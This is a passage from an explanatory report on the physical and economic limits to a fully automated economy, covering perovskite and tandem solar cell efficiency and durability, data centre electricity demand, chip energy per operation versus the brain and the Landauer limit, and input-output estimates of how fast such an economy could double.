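| Perovskite on silicon | 35.5% | 29.4% (1.7 m²) | 43% |

A silicon module reaches 93% of the efficiency of the record silicon cell. The equivalent figure is 83% for a perovskite-silicon module and only 70% for a perovskite module. The Chinese company UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales developed the perovskite module together. Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026) reports that they had already reached 23.5% on a piece 30 centimetres square. Fraunhofer tested the larger module, but the partners have not published an independent certificate. Small perovskite cells nearly match silicon, so most of the remaining difficulty is coating large areas evenly.

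Measured efficiency also depends on how testers define the cell's area. Many record measurements use a mask that shades the edges of the cell, where losses are greatest. LONGi's 28.1% silicon cell from the mid-2026 tables was measured with a mask, and pv magazine reports 27.8% for a different LONGi cell measured without one. The difference is small for silicon, but the edges make up a large part of a 0.05-square-centimetre cell.

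Modules on sale are a few percentage points below the record efficiencies. Ordinary silicon panels convert 22% to 24% of sunlight into electricity, and LONGi mass-produces modules with efficiencies of 25% and above. Binder's figure of 25% therefore matches a good commercial panel in 2026 and requires no new physics.

Outdoors, a panel's average output over a year is far below its rating. A square metre of 25% panel is rated at 250 watts because testers shine 1,000 watts of light on it, but at Binder's sunny site it averages 40 watts, or 16% of its rating. Night and low sun account for most of the difference. Silicon panels also lose roughly 0.3% of their output for each degree above 25 °C, so one at 55 °C loses about 9%. Dust, wiring and the conversion to alternating current cause further losses.

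Most stacked (tandem) cells have only two electrical contacts, so the same current must flow through every layer, and the layer that absorbs the fewest photons limits that current. Designers match the layers to the standard spectrum, but sunlight turns redder in the morning and evening, and the layers then no longer match. A tandem panel rated at 30% may therefore produce less electricity over a year than its rating implies.

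### How long perovskites last

Silicon panels typically lose about 0.5% of their output a year, and manufacturers guarantee them for 25 years or more. Perovskites break down much sooner. Moisture, heat, oxygen and light can all damage them, partly because the ions in the crystal can move.

Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes one form of this damage. The top layer of a stack needs a large band gap, which chemists obtain by mixing iodine and bromine in the perovskite. Under prolonged light the two separate into iodine-rich and bromine-rich regions, and the voltage falls. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences added a molecule that slows bromine clumping while the film forms. Light then converts this molecule into another that sits at the boundaries between crystal grains and keeps the ions in place.

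The team combined this perovskite with an organic cell, made of carbon-based molecules, and reached a certified steady efficiency of 28.04%. The cell kept 90% of its initial efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. If the lamps were as bright as full sunlight, the cell received about as much light in that time as a panel at a sunny site receives in four months. A silicon panel takes roughly twenty years to lose 10% of its efficiency.

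Some cells do better, such as the perovskite-CIGS cell that DexScience describes, which kept 98% of its performance over 1,000 hours. But even that test is short compared with the life of a power station, and a steady laboratory test leaves out the daily heating and cooling that strain a panel's layers and seals. Manufacturers can speed up ageing with extra heat or light, but they cannot be sure the same faults will appear in the field.

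Record tables do not always show this weakness. Green and colleagues label their perovskite entries as initial performance or note that stability was not investigated. *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)* (2026) instead ranks new cells partly by the energy they deliver during a stability test, so a stable cell with an initial efficiency of 25% can rank above one that starts at 28% but degrades.

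Panel durability would matter less to a machine economy that grew very fast. If the number of panels doubled every year, half of them would always be less than a year old. This advantage would disappear once the economy had filled its land, because every new panel would then replace an old one.

### Plants, heat engines and wind turbines

Photosynthesis stores 3% to 6% of the energy in sunlight at best, much less than a solar panel converts. Plants can use only about half of that energy, and the chemical reactions keep about 30% of the usable half, or 15% of the total. Plants then use some of that to maintain themselves, and many also lose some to photorespiration, a reaction in which an enzyme captures oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. Most crops average well under 3% over a year.

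Plants produce fuel that can be stored, whereas a solar panel produces electricity that somebody must use or store at once. A fairer comparison adds equipment that uses the panel's electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Blankenship and colleagues made this comparison in *Science* in 2011. They estimated that a system with a panel that is 18% efficient would store 10% to 11% of the sunlight as fuel, compared with 5% to 7% for algae at their peak and 4.3% for crops such as maize during the best part of the growing season. Panel efficiency has risen by about a third since then.

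Solar heat engines use mirrors to heat a fluid that drives a turbine or piston. An ideal engine could match the best stacks of cells. A hotter absorber makes the engine more efficient but also radiates more energy away, so under full concentration efficiency peaks at 85%, with the absorber at about 2,500 K. No practical turbine can run that hot. Commercial plants work at 400 to 565 °C and convert about 15% to 20% of the direct sunlight over a year. Small engines mounted on mirrored dishes have slightly exceeded 30% at their best. Heat has the advantage that operators can store it cheaply in tanks of molten salt and generate electricity after dark.

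Wind turbines have a limit of their own, which the German physicist Albert Betz published in 1920. A turbine takes energy from the wind by slowing it, but if it stopped the air completely, no more could get through. Suppose the wind arrives at speed v and leaves at speed w. The air crosses the blades at the average of the two, so the share of the wind's energy that the turbine captures is:

½ (1 + w/v)(1 − w²/v²)

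A wind turbine can capture the largest share of the wind's energy when the air leaves at a third of its original speed. That share, the Betz limit, is 16/27, or 59.3%. Large modern turbines reach 45% to 50%, so they have little left to gain. The limit applies to the energy in the air that passes through the blades and doesn't measure how much power an area of land can supply. Large wind farms space their turbines widely and typically average only one to three watts per square metre of land, compared with the solar panel's 40.

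### What better cells are worth

Solar conversion efficiency has little effect on the maximum size of a machine economy. The table shows the gain in output over an ordinary 22%-efficient panel of the same area.

| New efficiency | Output from the same area | Doublings | Extra years at a continuous growth rate of 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.5% (record perovskite-silicon cell) | 1.6 times | 0.7 | 3.2 |
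| 43% (limit for perovskite on silicon) | 2.0 times | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 68.7% (infinitely many layers) | 3.1 times | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| 86.8% (the same, full concentration) | 3.9 times | 2.0 | 9.2 |

Replacing an ordinary panel with the ultimate stack of cells would quadruple output. An economy that doubled every year would use up that gain in two years. The last row also overstates output, because it does not subtract the scattered light that concentrators cannot use.

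Efficiency has a larger effect on the speed of growth. A panel that produces twice as many watts per square metre needs half as much glass, metal, wiring and land for each watt. If E is the energy needed to make a square metre of panel, S the average sunlight falling on it and η its efficiency, the energy payback time is:

T = E / (ηS)

The ceiling on the growth rate is 1/T, so it rises in proportion to efficiency. Suppose a 22%-efficient panel generates as much energy in one year as it took to make. A field of these panels that put all its output into making more panels would take 6.9 years to grow a thousandfold. With 35.5%-efficient panels that took the same energy to make, it would take 4.3 years.

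More efficient solar cells often take more energy to make. A perovskite film adds little material to a silicon cell, since it is less than a hundredth as thick as the silicon, but manufacturers grow the record concentrator cells slowly, layer by layer, from scarce elements such as gallium and indium. A panel that had half the efficiency but took a quarter of the energy to make would let an economy grow twice as fast, provided it had enough land. Some engineers have designed thin, short-lived panels for that reason.

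## Observed power use: data centres, chips and brains

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). That is an average of 55 GW, or slightly more than 1.5% of all electricity. About 1,400 square kilometres of solar panels, a little less than the area of Greater London, could generate as much if they averaged 40 watts per square metre, Binder's figure for a sunny site. Sunlight is therefore far from limiting AI today, but many developers of new data centres expect to wait years for power.

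### How much of the electricity goes to AI

Data centres of all kinds, including those that run email, video and banking, use 1.5% of world electricity, a figure often quoted as AI's share. The IEA gives separate figures for AI-focused data centres, which contain large numbers of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It expects their consumption to more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, or 0.5% of world electricity. This only approximates AI's share, because some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

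| | Recent use | Average power | Forecast | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, world | 485 TWh (2025) | 55 GW | 950 TWh (2030) | 108 GW |
| AI-focused data centres, world | About 150 TWh (2025) | 17 GW | 465 TWh (2030) | 53 GW |
| All data centres, United States | 176 TWh (2023) | 20 GW | 325–580 TWh (2028) | 37–66 GW |

Electricity use grew by 50% at AI-focused data centres in 2025 and by 17% at data centres as a whole, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

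Nachtrieb and Smith project that AI's electricity demand will match the rest of the world's around 2050. By these figures, their starting share for AI is several times too high, but their 15% growth rate is well below what AI-focused sites achieved in 2025. If demand from those sites kept growing by 50% a year and other demand grew by 2.9%, the two would be equal around 2039. At the slower rate in the IEA's forecast, they would be equal in the early 2050s.

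The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) forecast that all data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030. The agency's newest figure is roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and plan to invest about 75% more in 2026. The IEA still left its 2030 forecast almost unchanged in spring 2026 because it expects equipment shortages to hold back construction.

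Even the figures for past use are estimates. The IEA calculates them from the number of servers shipped, because few operators publish meter readings. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, just over a quarter of the world total, and the IEA inferred Amazon's share from its water use.

The American figures in the table come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) converts them into power and finds that the United States would need to add 3.4 to 9.2 GW of average supply for data centres every year from 2023 to 2028. The top of the range is almost three times the bottom, even though the forecast covers only five years.

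### Announced capacity

Announcements suggest far more growth than these forecasts. By December 2024, large electricity users in Texas had asked to connect 63 GW of new demand, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The total passed 230 GW in January 2026, while the highest demand the Texas grid has served is 85 GW. The IEA expects developers to build only a limited and uncertain share of these projects. It also checked satellite images for American data centres planned with their own gas-fired power stations, and found that land clearing or construction had started at about a fifth of them.

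A finished data centre's capacity also overstates its power use. Epoch AI's figure of 1,037 megawatts for the largest site is the most its computing equipment could draw. Operators fill buildings with servers gradually, often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, and rarely run every chip at full power. Turyshev calculates that if equipment runs at half its rated power on average, the 66 GW in the high American forecast requires 132 GW of installed capacity.

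Some of the announced growth is real, however. The same satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to more than doubling each year.

### What holds up new sites

A developer can finish a data centre in two or three years, but the equipment that brings electricity to it often takes longer.

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 2–3 years |
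| New chip factory | About 2 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places |

Grid connections take a long time partly because the operator has to study each request. A site that draws a gigawatt can overload lines far from where it connects, so engineers work out which lines and substations need upgrading before they approve it. Speculative requests go through the same process and delay serious ones. Some grid operators now demand larger deposits, or connect whichever project is ready first. Others offer earlier connections to data centres that agree to use less power when supply is short.

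Local politics also causes delays. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American projects worth a planned $98 billion were blocked or held up. The IEA reports that several governments have paused data centre approvals while grid operators work through the backlog. Singapore did so in 2019 and has since begun accepting applications for limited capacity.

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, but they must then wait for turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators in case one fails, and its power use can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that such a site must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand requires. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of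 gas generation of this kind by 2030. Technology companies have also signed agreements linked to 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, but the first are unlikely to run before about 2030.

All of these are shortages of equipment, permits and time. Energy supply is growing much faster than data centres can use it. Solar panels generated about 600 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, while data centres used about 70 TWh more. But the new solar power is spread across the world and stops at night, while a data centre needs power in one place at all hours. Turyshev, who studies data centres in orbit as a way round this problem, also concludes that the limit on the ground is often grid connections, transmission lines and delivery times rather than annual energy supply.

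A machine economy that doubled every year could not wait five years for a turbine. It would have to build turbine and transformer factories as fast as it built data centres, or find designs that needed fewer turbines and transformers.

### Whether power or chips run short first

In 2026, computer memory is at least as scarce as power. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. This memory takes three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and each new generation of AI hardware uses more of it. A leading system had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' inventories fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

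Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory factories can make enough memory for at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. That limit applies worldwide, however much power a site has. Power shortages are more local, so a company that cannot connect to the grid in Virginia may be able to in Norway or Malaysia, if it can get the chips.

Data centre costs also suggest that power is scarce mainly because new supply takes so long to arrive. An advanced AI site costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers, or five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station of the same capacity. Its owner could pay several times the usual price for a generator without adding much to the total, but would lose a great deal if the computers sat idle for a year. This explains why developers order turbines and sign contracts for reactors that do not yet exist.

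Chip supply therefore seems to be the main limit on worldwide growth in AI computing until about the end of 2027, while power supply limits where companies can install chips and delays many individual sites. After that, power could become the main worldwide limit, because a new memory factory takes about two years to open, while a grid connection requested in 2026 may not be ready until the 2030s.

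### Energy per computation

The usual measure of computing speed in AI is the number of arithmetic operations per second. One PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second. A current AI server with eight processors can perform about 30 PFLOP/s, using numbers only eight bits long, and draws about 12 kilowatts:

12,000 W / 30 PFLOP/s = 400 W per PFLOP/s

Each operation takes 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Cooling and power conversion add 10% to 20% to this figure in the best data centres and 50% to 70% in older ones.

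The 30 PFLOP/s is also a peak that real programs do not reach. Processors are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other processors, and a large training run typically achieves between a third and a half of the peak. Each PFLOP/s achieved in practice therefore uses closer to 1,000 watts than 400.

### Comparison with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same work. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith surveyed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts the signals passing through synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the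 effect of each signal, matching the brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second (0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s).

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1 PFLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. At that speed, today's servers use 400 watts, 20 times the brain's 20 watts. They would use 4 watts at the low end of the range, a fifth of the brain's power, and 40,000 watts at the high end, 2,000 times the brain's power. This range is too wide to show whether the brain or the chip is more efficient.

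Accounting for working hours narrows the gap. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, but the brain uses 20 watts throughout, or about 88 watt-hours per hour worked. This reduces the central estimate of the gap from twentyfold to less than fivefold. The food, heating and transport that keep a worker alive and get them to the office take far more energy than the brain does. However, the comparison counts only computing, and a machine that moves things also needs energy for its body.

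AI systems can already do some tasks, such as translation, with much less computing than a continuous 1 PFLOP/s. Carlsmith's figure is more relevant to how many machine workers a given energy supply could support, because it is an estimate of what general human-level work requires.

### The Landauer limit

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961. A bit can be either 0 or 1. Erasing it means putting it into one known state, say 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat:

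E = kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 K, Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. A French and German group tested the principle in 2012 with a tiny glass bead that could sit in either of two hollows made by a laser. They used the bead's position as a bit and erased it by pushing the bead into one chosen hollow. Slower erasure released less heat, down to a level close to Landauer's limit.

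An ordinary computer constantly erases bits because most of its logic gates lose information. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

An arithmetic operation on eight-bit numbers involves hundreds of gates. If it erases 1,000 bits, its Landauer limit is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and today's servers use more than 100,000 times that much energy.

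### How much better ordinary chips can get

Ordinary chips will stop improving long before they reach the Landauer limit. A chip represents a bit as electric charge on a wire and the transistors connected to it. Each time the bit changes from 1 to 0, the circuit turns the stored energy into heat. Designers can reduce that energy by lowering the voltage, but if they lower it too far, random thermal motion flips bits and more current leaks through transistors that should be off. Sending a number across a chip on long wires can take more energy than multiplying it.

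Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated these losses separately in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). CMOS is the transistor technology used in nearly all current chips. The paper's central estimate, with wide uncertainty, was that CMOS processors could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were at the time.

| | Energy per operation | Power for 1 PFLOP/s |
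|---|---|---|
| AI server today | 4 × 10⁻¹³ J | 400 W |
| Human brain, if it does 1 PFLOP/s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 20 W |
| Server 200 times more efficient than today's | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 2 W |
| Landauer limit, erasing 1,000 bits per operation | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 0.003 W |

The third row is generous, because chips have used up part of the 200-fold gain since 2023 and the rest of the server would have to improve as much as its processors. The IEA, using data from Epoch AI, finds that leading AI chips have done 30% to 40% more computing per watt each year over the past decade, and that progress is gradually slowing. At 30% to 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take 16 to 20 years.

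### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that erased almost nothing could in principle use less energy. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any calculation could be done this way. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies the final answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory is back in its starting state. This avoids erasing the intermediate results, but it needs extra memory and roughly twice as many steps.

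The circuits also have to recover their energy. An ordinary chip charges a wire by connecting it suddenly to a fixed voltage, which wastes half the energy supplied. It wastes the other half when it discharges the wire. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually and later returns the charge to the power supply. The energy lost in each step is proportional to the speed, so a circuit that runs ten times more slowly loses about a tenth as much in each step.

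If reversible chips run at a tenth of the speed, ten times as many are needed to do the same work in the same time. That is a poor trade-off while memory and processors are scarce, and manufacturing the extra chips would slow a fast-growing machine economy. Reversible computing would be more valuable to an economy that had stopped growing because it could not get more energy or shed more heat, since it could keep adding slow chips to get more computing from the same power.

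Start-ups such as Vaire Computing have made test chips that recover some of their energy, but no commercial AI system uses the technique. The gain is also limited because current leaks through a transistor for as long as it is powered, so slower calculations lose more energy to leakage.

### Whether efficiency will solve the problem

A common reply to worries about AI's energy use is that computers keep getting more efficient. The best evidence for this comes from the 2010s. Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Companies had moved their work from half-idle servers in back rooms to large, well-run sites with efficient cooling.

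Operators can make most of those savings only once. The best data centres now use only 10% to 20% more power than their computers alone, so perfect cooling would save them little.

Software has improved faster than hardware. According to research cited by the IEA, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together with better chips, this would cut the energy for the same result by almost three-quarters a year. The IEA estimates an even larger recent improvement of tenfold or more a year for each AI task, because operators have also learned to answer many requests at once and to use small models for simple jobs.

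Even so, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold, they must have done about fifteen times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind as before. AI companies reported only three times as many active users, so people were also asking for more. The IEA roughly estimates that a short answer from a medium-sized model takes about 0.05 watt-hours in the processors, while an AI agent that reasons through a task in several steps can use 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. Agents can also work while nobody is waiting for an answer, so the hours in a person's day no longer limit how much computing that person can use.

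Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The pattern does not always hold. Efficiency would reduce AI's electricity use if people ran out of things they wanted AI to do, but demand in 2025 showed no sign of this.

Chip efficiency is improving more slowly than computing capacity is growing. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A gain of 30% to 40% a year in computing per watt offsets about a quarter of that growth, measured in doublings. At 3.3-fold a year, computing capacity would grow 200-fold, matching all the efficiency improvement left in ordinary chips, in less than four and a half years. A machine economy that doubled its computing every year would reach that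 point in less than eight years.

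## Economic statistics: how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

A machine economy could double its computing every year only if it also doubled the mines, steel mills, factories and power stations needed to make and run the chips. Binder's estimate of about one doubling a year comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses US government statistics to calculate how fast all of these could grow together if machines did all the work and industries kept their 2017 production methods. The statistics come from surveys of an economy that relies on human labour, so the estimate depends on the assumption that they also apply to a fully automated one.

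### Calculating the growth rate

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US table covers 2017, and Binder uses 398 of its sectors. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that industries own and how fast they wear out.

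Three matrices (grids of numbers) hold this information. Each has a row for every product and a column for every industry:

- **A** holds the inputs that production uses up, such as the dollars of steel that go into each dollar's worth of cars.
- **K** holds capital, such as the dollars of machine tools a car factory must own for each dollar of yearly output.
- **D** holds wear, such as the dollars of machine tools a car factory must replace each year for each dollar of yearly output.

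Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. After industries replace their used-up inputs and worn-out equipment, (I − A − D)x remains, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. An economy growing at rate g must add gKx of new capital each year. If it reinvests everything, the two are equal:

(I − A − D)x = gKx

Rearranging gives:

(I − A − D)⁻¹K x = (1/g) x

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Here x is an eigenvector of (I − A − D)⁻¹K, with eigenvalue 1/g. Only the largest eigenvalue belongs to a mix in which every industry's output is positive, so the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest possible with all output reinvested, is the inverse of that eigenvalue. Different prices would rescale the matrix's rows and columns but leave the eigenvalue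 unchanged, so a table in dollars can describe physical growth.

Suppose a hypothetical economy produces only energy and machines. One machine can either supply one unit of energy a year or make two new machines a year. Each new machine takes 0.3 units of energy to make, and nothing wears out. If the economy has 80 machines, 50 of them can make 100 new machines a year, using the 30 units of energy that the other 30 supply. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 100/80, or 1.25 a year, and doubles in under seven months.

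The matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹K for this economy is:

| | For a unit of yearly energy output | For a unit of yearly machine output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy needed | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Machines needed | 1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the matrix by the yearly outputs, 30 units of energy and 100 machines, gives 24 and 80. Both are 0.8 times the outputs, so the eigenvalue is 0.8 years and the growth rate is 1/0.8, or 1.25 a year. If energy were free, every machine could make machines, and growth would be 1/0.5, or 2 a year. If 5% of the machines wore out each year, growth would fall from 1.25 to 1.20 a year.

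The diagonal of the matrix gives each sector's payback time, which is how long its equipment must run to produce as much of the sector's own product as went into building it. This is 0.3 years for energy and 0.5 years for machines. As with the field of solar panels, the inverse of each payback time is an upper limit on the growth rate, here 3.3 and 2 a year. The example economy grows much more slowly than either limit because its machines have to do two jobs.

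### Results for the US economy

Binder replaces human labour by adding two sectors, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, so it replaces about four full-time workers. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and networking, and replaces about 130 workers if Carlsmith's central estimate of how much computing the brain does is right. Together they replace a worker for roughly 8% of today's wage.

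The table shows the yearly growth rate, with the doubling time in months in brackets. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added in turn | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed round the clock | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14) | 0.85 (10) | 1.38 (6) |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.56 (15) | 0.79 (11) | 1.26 (7) |
| Mines and wells need twice as much capital | 0.51 (16) | 0.70 (12) | 1.20 (7) |
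| Construction delays | 0.45 (18) | 0.59 (14) | 0.95 (9) |
| Consumption | 0.23 (36) | 0.32 (26) | 0.57 (15) |

The middle column still allows for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the middle and right-hand columns, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews but could not eliminate it.

The growth rate is more sensitive to the price of machine labour than Binder's essay suggests. The essay says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In the middle column of the series, that rise lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. The top of Carlsmith's range is a hundred times the central estimate.

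In an economy growing at its maximum rate, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5% and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Binder's comparison of 18 industrial countries, based on coarser tables, gives growth rates similar to the American one. It leaves out China because Binder could not find reliable data.

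### Mines, oil wells and the switch to solar

Ore gets poorer as miners use up the best deposits. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment would require mining roughly as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Ore mined today averages about 0.5% copper, but the poorest ore needed for that doubling contains about 0.37%, so mines would have to dig and crush more rock for each extra tonne of metal. This would have little effect on growth, because mines are a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year.

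Oil is a more serious constraint. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable total, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas wells needed five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Growth would be slower still without fossil fuels. At the costs forecast for 2030, the rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder accepted a reader's point that four hours of storage is not enough to keep factories running through the night. A solar economy would therefore need more batteries or have to stop work after dark.

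These figures suggest that the table above overstates growth. Its third row is meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch to renewable power, yet growth in that row falls only to 0.70. Growth in an economy that burned no fossil fuels would be closer to 0.45, even before allowing for construction delays.

### Construction delays

A half-built factory produces nothing, while the rest of the economy keeps growing. Suppose that capital could reproduce itself at rate r if new equipment started work at once, but that it takes τ years to start. The actual growth rate g then satisfies:

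g = r e^(−gτ)

A six-month delay cuts an economy's growth rate from 1 to 0.70 per year, or from 10 to 2.65 per year. Delays therefore matter much more in a fast-growing economy, where better machines bring smaller and smaller gains.

The table assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If equipment arrived at once but buildings took a year, growth in the middle column, before allowing for depletion, would fall from 0.79 to 0.60. If buildings took two years, it would fall to 0.49. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla completed its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install some of the materials only near the end.

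Binder later collected construction and production times for individual industries and got a similar growth rate, 0.68 a year. The calculation leaves out permits and the years customers wait for turbines and transformers, the latter on the grounds that most of that time is spent queueing rather than manufacturing. That is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough turbine factories, but it makes the result a poor guide to the first few years, when the queues would still exist.

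### Consumption

The maximum growth rate assumes that people get none of the extra output. A standard formula in economics, from work by Frank Ramsey, gives the growth rate that best balances present and future consumption:

growth = (g − ρ)/γ

Here ρ measures how much people discount the future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of γ range from about 1 to 2. In the bottom row of the table, the economy reinvests between half and three-fifths of its output.

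In Binder's essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, before allowing for delays. The flow of goods to people would double just as often. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries start equal, and each would grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if it reinvested all its output. If one does and the other reinvests only half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years.

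### Whether energy sets the pace

A later version of the calculation gives each sector's payback time. It assumes round-the-clock staffing and removes buildings and equipment that exist only for human workers, but it leaves out delays, depletion and consumption. The all-electric case replaces fossil fuels with electricity from large solar farms.

| | Payback with today's energy mix (days) | Growth ceiling (per year) | Payback when all-electric and solar (days) | Growth ceiling (per year) |
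|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 9.0 | 4 | 89 |
| Power generation | 30 | 12.3 | 572 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 12.6 | 29 | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 20.1 | 19 | 19.0 |
| Computing | 10 | 35.8 | 10 | 35.6 |
| **Growth of the whole economy** | | **1.15** | | **0.48** |

With today's energy mix, no single sector limits growth. Oil and gas has the longest payback time, but its ceiling of 9 a year is far above the actual rate of 1.15. The economy grows more slowly than any sector's ceiling because the sectors all need one another's products, as in the two-product example. If energy were free, the rate would rise to about 1.5, where the industries that make machinery and steel would limit it.

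In the solar economy, power generation limits growth. Its payback time is nearly 1.6 years, so the economy cannot grow faster than 0.64 a year, however quickly it makes steel or robots. It grows at 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months, and free energy would roughly triple that rate. Energy therefore slows a machine economy greatly if it runs on today's solar panels, but only modestly if it burns fossil fuels. Binder later designed a much lighter solar grid to try to shorten this payback time.

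### A simpler estimate

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar doubling time with two shorter calculations. The first starts with American manufacturers, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the research note misprints both figures as billions). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that the gains from running day and night would outweigh the cost of robots, and that AI management could make the factories two to four times as productive, which reduces the doubling time to a year or less.

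The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. The robots would also have to build new factories quickly, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve that estimate because AI would replace the human planners and engineers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this method.

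Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling at about a year in the main text of their research note, but at "a few years" in the last lines of the appendix. Their agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory comparison. The two calculations do differ in scope, since Davidson and Hadshar count only manufacturing, while Binder also includes the mines, power stations and construction firms that supply it.

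### Fixed recipes

An input-output table assumes a fixed mix of inputs for every product, although firms would change the mix if labour became almost free. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that better mixes would make growth faster. With construction delays included, removing offices, payroll departments, drivers' cabs and other things that only human workers need raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Binder is most confident about this change.

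Three less certain changes raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41:

- AI managers could bring average factories closer to the best ones.
- Factories could use more labour and less machinery.
- Manufacturers could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would still be running when the economy was a billion times larger, so most of that durability is wasted.

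The estimates of how far equipment costs could fall are particularly weak. The AI model Claude produced them by considering the main components of each type of equipment, and no measurements support them.

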